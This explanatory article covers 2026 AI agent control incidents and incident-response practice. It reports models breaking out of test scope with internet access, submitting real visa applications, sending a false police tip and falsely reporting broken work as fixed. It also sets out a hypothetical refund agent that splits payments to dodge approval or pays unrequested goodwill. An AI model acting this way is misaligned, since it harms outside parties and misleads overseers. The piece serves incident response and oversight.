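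*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's first search missed an incident because the AI agent it used to search quickly overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. In August, staff came across these runs while collecting records for the evaluator METR and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

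The cause is open to dispute. Stan (2026) writes in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the test environment had accidentally misled the model, so this was not a case of a model deciding to break out. Anthropic accepts that its operational security failed, but in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) it also blames the models' behaviour, citing "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

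### An open connection in a British test

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute helps distinguish between these explanations. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a similar exercise but deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published a report on 4 August and has since stopped leaving internet access on by default.

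Nobody had misconfigured the connection in that test, so a wrong setting can't fully explain the incidents. But closing the connection would have prevented both sets of incidents, whatever the model's reasoning. An organisation that deploys an agent can do this today, whereas it can't retrain the model.

All these models ran without the cyber-security safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products. The tests therefore show what can happen when an agent's only limit is an instruction, but they are much weaker evidence of how a released model with a refund tool would behave.

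### Visa applications and a false police tip

Some failures involve no hacking. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes two such failures that Anthropic disclosed in October. In one, a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When it failed to load, the model found the live form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It did this in May and again in August, submitting 20 incomplete visa applications in total. The department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems. Anthropic itself informed the government.

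Neither a block on live websites nor an approval step stopped the submissions. When the model met an obstacle, it found another way to finish the form. The retailer should therefore decide in advance what its agent does when the refund tool times out, and passing the case to staff is the obvious choice. The retailer should also make sure that the test copy of the agent holds no credential that the live payment system accepts. Otherwise, a practice refund can become a real one.

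In the other case, a model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so better monitoring could have shortened the delay by weeks, compared with days for quicker notification.

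Staff can do this kind of monitoring without reading transcripts. If all of an agent's network traffic passes through one gateway that logs it, they can look up which outside addresses the agent contacted. Anthropic had to search millions of transcripts for signs of contact.

### A study of agents in daily use

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested agents in a setting closer to an office. They put six agents on a live Discord chat server, gave them email accounts and persistent file storage, and let them run any command. The agents had instructions to help any researcher who asked. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with them freely, some making ordinary requests and others probing for weaknesses. The team recorded ten vulnerabilities and six safe behaviours.

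The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* describes an agent that wrecked its own mail program, then reported the problem as fixed. Advani's simulated agents made similar false reports about refunds. In the email case, a narrow "delete this message" tool would have kept the damage small.

The study was designed to find weaknesses, so its set-up appropriately made failures likely. Few companies would knowingly give an agent unrestricted commands and tell it to help whoever asks. But the retailer's agent also takes requests from strangers all day, and the retailer's main protection is that the agent can do only a few things for them.

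### What the cases can't show about frequency

These cases do not support a single failure rate, because the two available figures differ by a factor of almost 5,000. In the British test, the model overstepped in about one run in five. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) puts Anthropic's first three incidents at six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500.

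Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what was counted. The institute counted any action outside the scope of one exercise, with one model and an open connection. Anthropic counted only break-ins, across several models and many exercises, and its search had missed some relevant runs. The British test had only 43 runs, so even the rate for that same test could plausibly be anywhere between 11% and 35%.

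Published cases are also a selected group, because someone had to look for them, recognise them and choose to disclose them. Anthropic features heavily here partly because it searched and published, and a company with no known incidents may not have looked. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at the leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. That is a guess about undetected events, but Anthropic's experience makes it hard to dismiss. A month after reporting that its huge scan had found nothing else as severe, the company disclosed the visa applications and the police tip. These incidents may have been too minor to count, or outside the searched records.

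Companies started searching for failures in July, so the rise in reports since then doesn't show that agents have become more dangerous either. A single well-documented case can show that a failure is possible, which safeguard was missing and how long detection took.

The retailer has to calculate a rate from its own records. If its policy check refuses 12 of 24,000 refund calls in a month, the rate is one in 2,000 for its own agent, tools and customers. This leaves out anything the check missed, but it is still more useful to the retailer than any number from a hacking exercise.

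### What counts as a control incident

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling such failures. Throughout, they use the term "super intelligence (SI)", which Johnson describes as the one the US government now prefers. They define an "SI agent" as a system with at least one generative model, plus scaffolding that gives it tools. That describes an ordinary AI agent, so the term here doesn't mean that a system is smarter than people.

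An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that define their task or ensure human oversight. The policies can be explicit or implicit. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An event can qualify even if nobody outside the organisation is harmed. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

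A few invented events at the retailer show where the lines probably fall:

| Event | Classification |
|---|---|
| The agent splits a €200 refund into small payments to avoid approval, and a fault in the policy check lets them through | Control incident |
| The agent tries the same thing, and the policy check holds the payments | Near-miss |
| Hidden text in a complaint causes the agent to pay a stranger | Not mainly a control incident, because an attacker directed it |
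| A customer sends a false photograph, and the agent pays €40 within its limits | Neither |

The last two events may well be the most common ones for a refund agent. The definition suits a developer who wants to know whether a model exceeds its limits unprompted, but it is too narrow for a retailer deciding when to act. The retailer needs one response plan for all four events, and can classify them afterwards to guide the repair. An attack calls for better filtering of complaints, whereas an uninstructed action raises doubts about the model.

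### The ten practices

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and add that the practices may also apply to those who deploy such agents. NSA (2026) goes further in its press release and strongly encourages all organisations that use SI to adopt them. The ten practices follow the course of an incident:

- **Prepare:** (1) design and implement technical controls; (2) get the organisation and its staff ready to respond.
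- **Detect:** (3) monitor for unexpected activity; (4) validate and secure the monitors.
- **Respond:** (5) gather, keep and study the evidence; (6) limit the unwanted activity and stop it.
- **Recover:** (7) check that containment works, and reinforce it, before the agent resumes.
- **Report:** (8) coordinate with affected parties; (9) notify government; (10) share information publicly.

Many of the technical controls are familiar, such as least privilege and a short list of permitted network addresses. The agencies also tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Even for a shop, it is useful to assume that the agent will eventually run into any wrong setting.

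For practice 2, the agencies recommend severity scores, drills, outside auditors and a channel through which third parties can report a problem. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, suggests cataloguing an AI system's accounts and keys, mapping its data flows and writing down how it fails. He also wants a decision tree for containment that covers what the organisation can isolate without halting its business, and the consequences of doing nothing. The retailer could stop only the agent's payments and let it keep answering questions about deliveries. But if nobody knows the cause yet, the retailer should stop everything that changes a record or sends a message.

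Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying solely on other AI systems to monitor agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress earlier in October that leading companies do almost exactly that, because of the volume of data. The retailer has much less data and can check its bank records with simple arithmetic.

### Stopping the refund agent

Suppose the retailer switches its agent to a new model on a Monday night. On Tuesday, without being told to, the agent starts paying €20 in goodwill to customers who only asked where their parcel was. Each payment is below €50, goes to the right card and is less than the customer spent, so the policy check allows it. By 14:10 the agent has paid out €12,000, its usual daily total, and an alert reaches an employee. That total includes 250 of the goodwill payments, worth €5,000.

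She first revokes the agent's credentials, so the authorisation server stops issuing it tokens. Some payment systems accept an existing token until it expires, which could give the agent ten more minutes of access, so she also sets the policy check to refuse every refund call. If the agent has started sub-agents, she has to revoke their tokens too.

Revoking credentials does not stop actions that other systems have already accepted. Of the 250 payments, 90 are waiting in a batch that goes to the bank at 18:00. An employee has to hold the batch, remove those 90 and release the genuine refunds. Emails promising the money may be in another queue, as may orders that a second agent placed in response. A plan that covers only switching off the agent would miss all of these.

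Cutting off the agent's access is better than shutting down its machine, at least when the harm passes through systems the retailer controls, because it stops the agent from paying anyone while keeping its memory and current prompt intact for the investigation. Restarting the agent to see whether the fault goes away could destroy that evidence, as it would with OpenClaw's default logs. The retailer should copy the action log, memory, standing instructions, configuration, queue and bank records, and suspend any automatic deletion of them. According to Hoefer, the agencies want organisations to use such evidence to reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and write an after-action report.

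### Getting the money back

The retailer can cancel the 90 queued payments, but the other 160, worth €3,200, have already gone out and can't be recalled. To recover that money, it would have to ask the customers to return it. This would cost about €670, at ten minutes per customer and €25 an hour, so the retailer would need to recover more than about a fifth of the total to come out ahead. The customers did nothing wrong, and many would resent the request, so writing off the €3,200 is probably the better choice.

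If the retailer charged some of these payments to sellers on its marketplace, it should reimburse those sellers in full, whether or not any customer repays the money. It should also look for customers whom the agent wrongly refused while it was malfunctioning, since they won't appear in a list of payments.

Some actions can't be undone. Nobody can recall an email that disclosed a customer's address, and correcting a false tip to the police doesn't return the hours an officer spent on it. For such actions, recovery mostly means limiting further harm, and prompt notice matters more.

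### Telling those affected and the authorities

A notice to the people affected should say what happened, what the retailer has done and whom to contact. The retailer can send it before finding the root cause. In the goodwill case, the customers need only a short message saying that the payment was a mistake and that they may keep it.

If the agent exposed personal data, the GDPR requires the retailer to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the retailer must also tell the people affected. The goodwill payments alone would probably not require either notice.

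In the United States, general rules on reporting are less settled. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransomware payments within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule that puts the law into effect was due in September but, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026), was still awaiting White House review in November. The rule covers cyber incidents, so it might not apply when an agent files unwanted forms without compromising any system.

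Hoefer reports that the White House has taken a stricter line with AI developers. In October, its task force on super intelligence said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put an official in charge of designing the process. The ten practices, published days later, are voluntary and include channels for reporting incidents and near-misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA.

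Organisations can also share what they learn outside formal reporting. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a workshop presentation, distinguishes a formal notification to a designated authority from a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. The exchange is well suited to near-misses. If several shops found that the same new model made unrequested goodwill payments, others could test for this before switching to that model.

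However, Hoefer points out that a frank report of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, is also valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. He cites the research group GovAI, which recommends extending reporting to near-misses and finding ways to encourage early, honest reports. Without some protection for such reports, companies have a reason to write little down. That would be a mistake for the retailer, because it can't fix a fault it hasn't described.

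### Testing before a restart

Practice 7 calls for stronger containment before an agent resumes, so going back to the old model isn't enough. The incident showed that the policy check didn't test whether the customer had claimed a refund. The retailer can require an open claim in its own records for every payment. The agent must not be able to create that claim itself, or it could still pay refunds that no customer had claimed.

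The retailer then repeats its tests of barred actions and runs its stored complaints through the agent. It should add some ordinary delivery questions to the stored set, which contained only complaints and would have missed this fault. The agent could restart with a daily cap of €3,000 and return to €15,000 after a week of clean checks.

Johnson reports that the agencies want executives to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart an agent, after hearing the risks. At the retailer, that executive is the manager who accepted the risk of unapproved refunds. The team that built the agent will usually be the most eager to restart it, which is a good reason for someone else to decide.

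### Outside victims

The retailer's plan works because the retailer sees the failure and bears most of the harm. Outsiders are in a worse position. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the ten practices for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The 2026 cases partly support him, since they show that outsiders may not discover a failure themselves. Two organisations learned of a break-in only because Anthropic told them, and the Philadelphia police had a false tip for about two months before anyone corrected it.

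Only the eighth of the ten practices is mainly about affected parties, although the channel for outside reports in practice 2 also helps them. Because the practices are voluntary, they give a victim no right to prompt notice, evidence or compensation. Such rights seem to need legislation rather than technical guidance for operators, but that doesn't help a victim while the legislation is missing.

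Responsibility is also unclear when several companies are involved. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 400 participants and lists how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. Until that is settled, the retailer can divide them in its contracts. These could require its supplier to report any relevant incident within a day, keep the logs and help trace the people affected.

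Outside organisations can also protect themselves by fixing common weaknesses such as weak passwords, which requires no knowledge of AI. According to Xinhua, the models in Anthropic's tests got in through such weaknesses, not through unknown flaws. The retailer can publish a contact address for sellers who are wrongly charged and strangers who receive someone else's data. A person should read those messages, because otherwise the agent that caused the problem might answer them.
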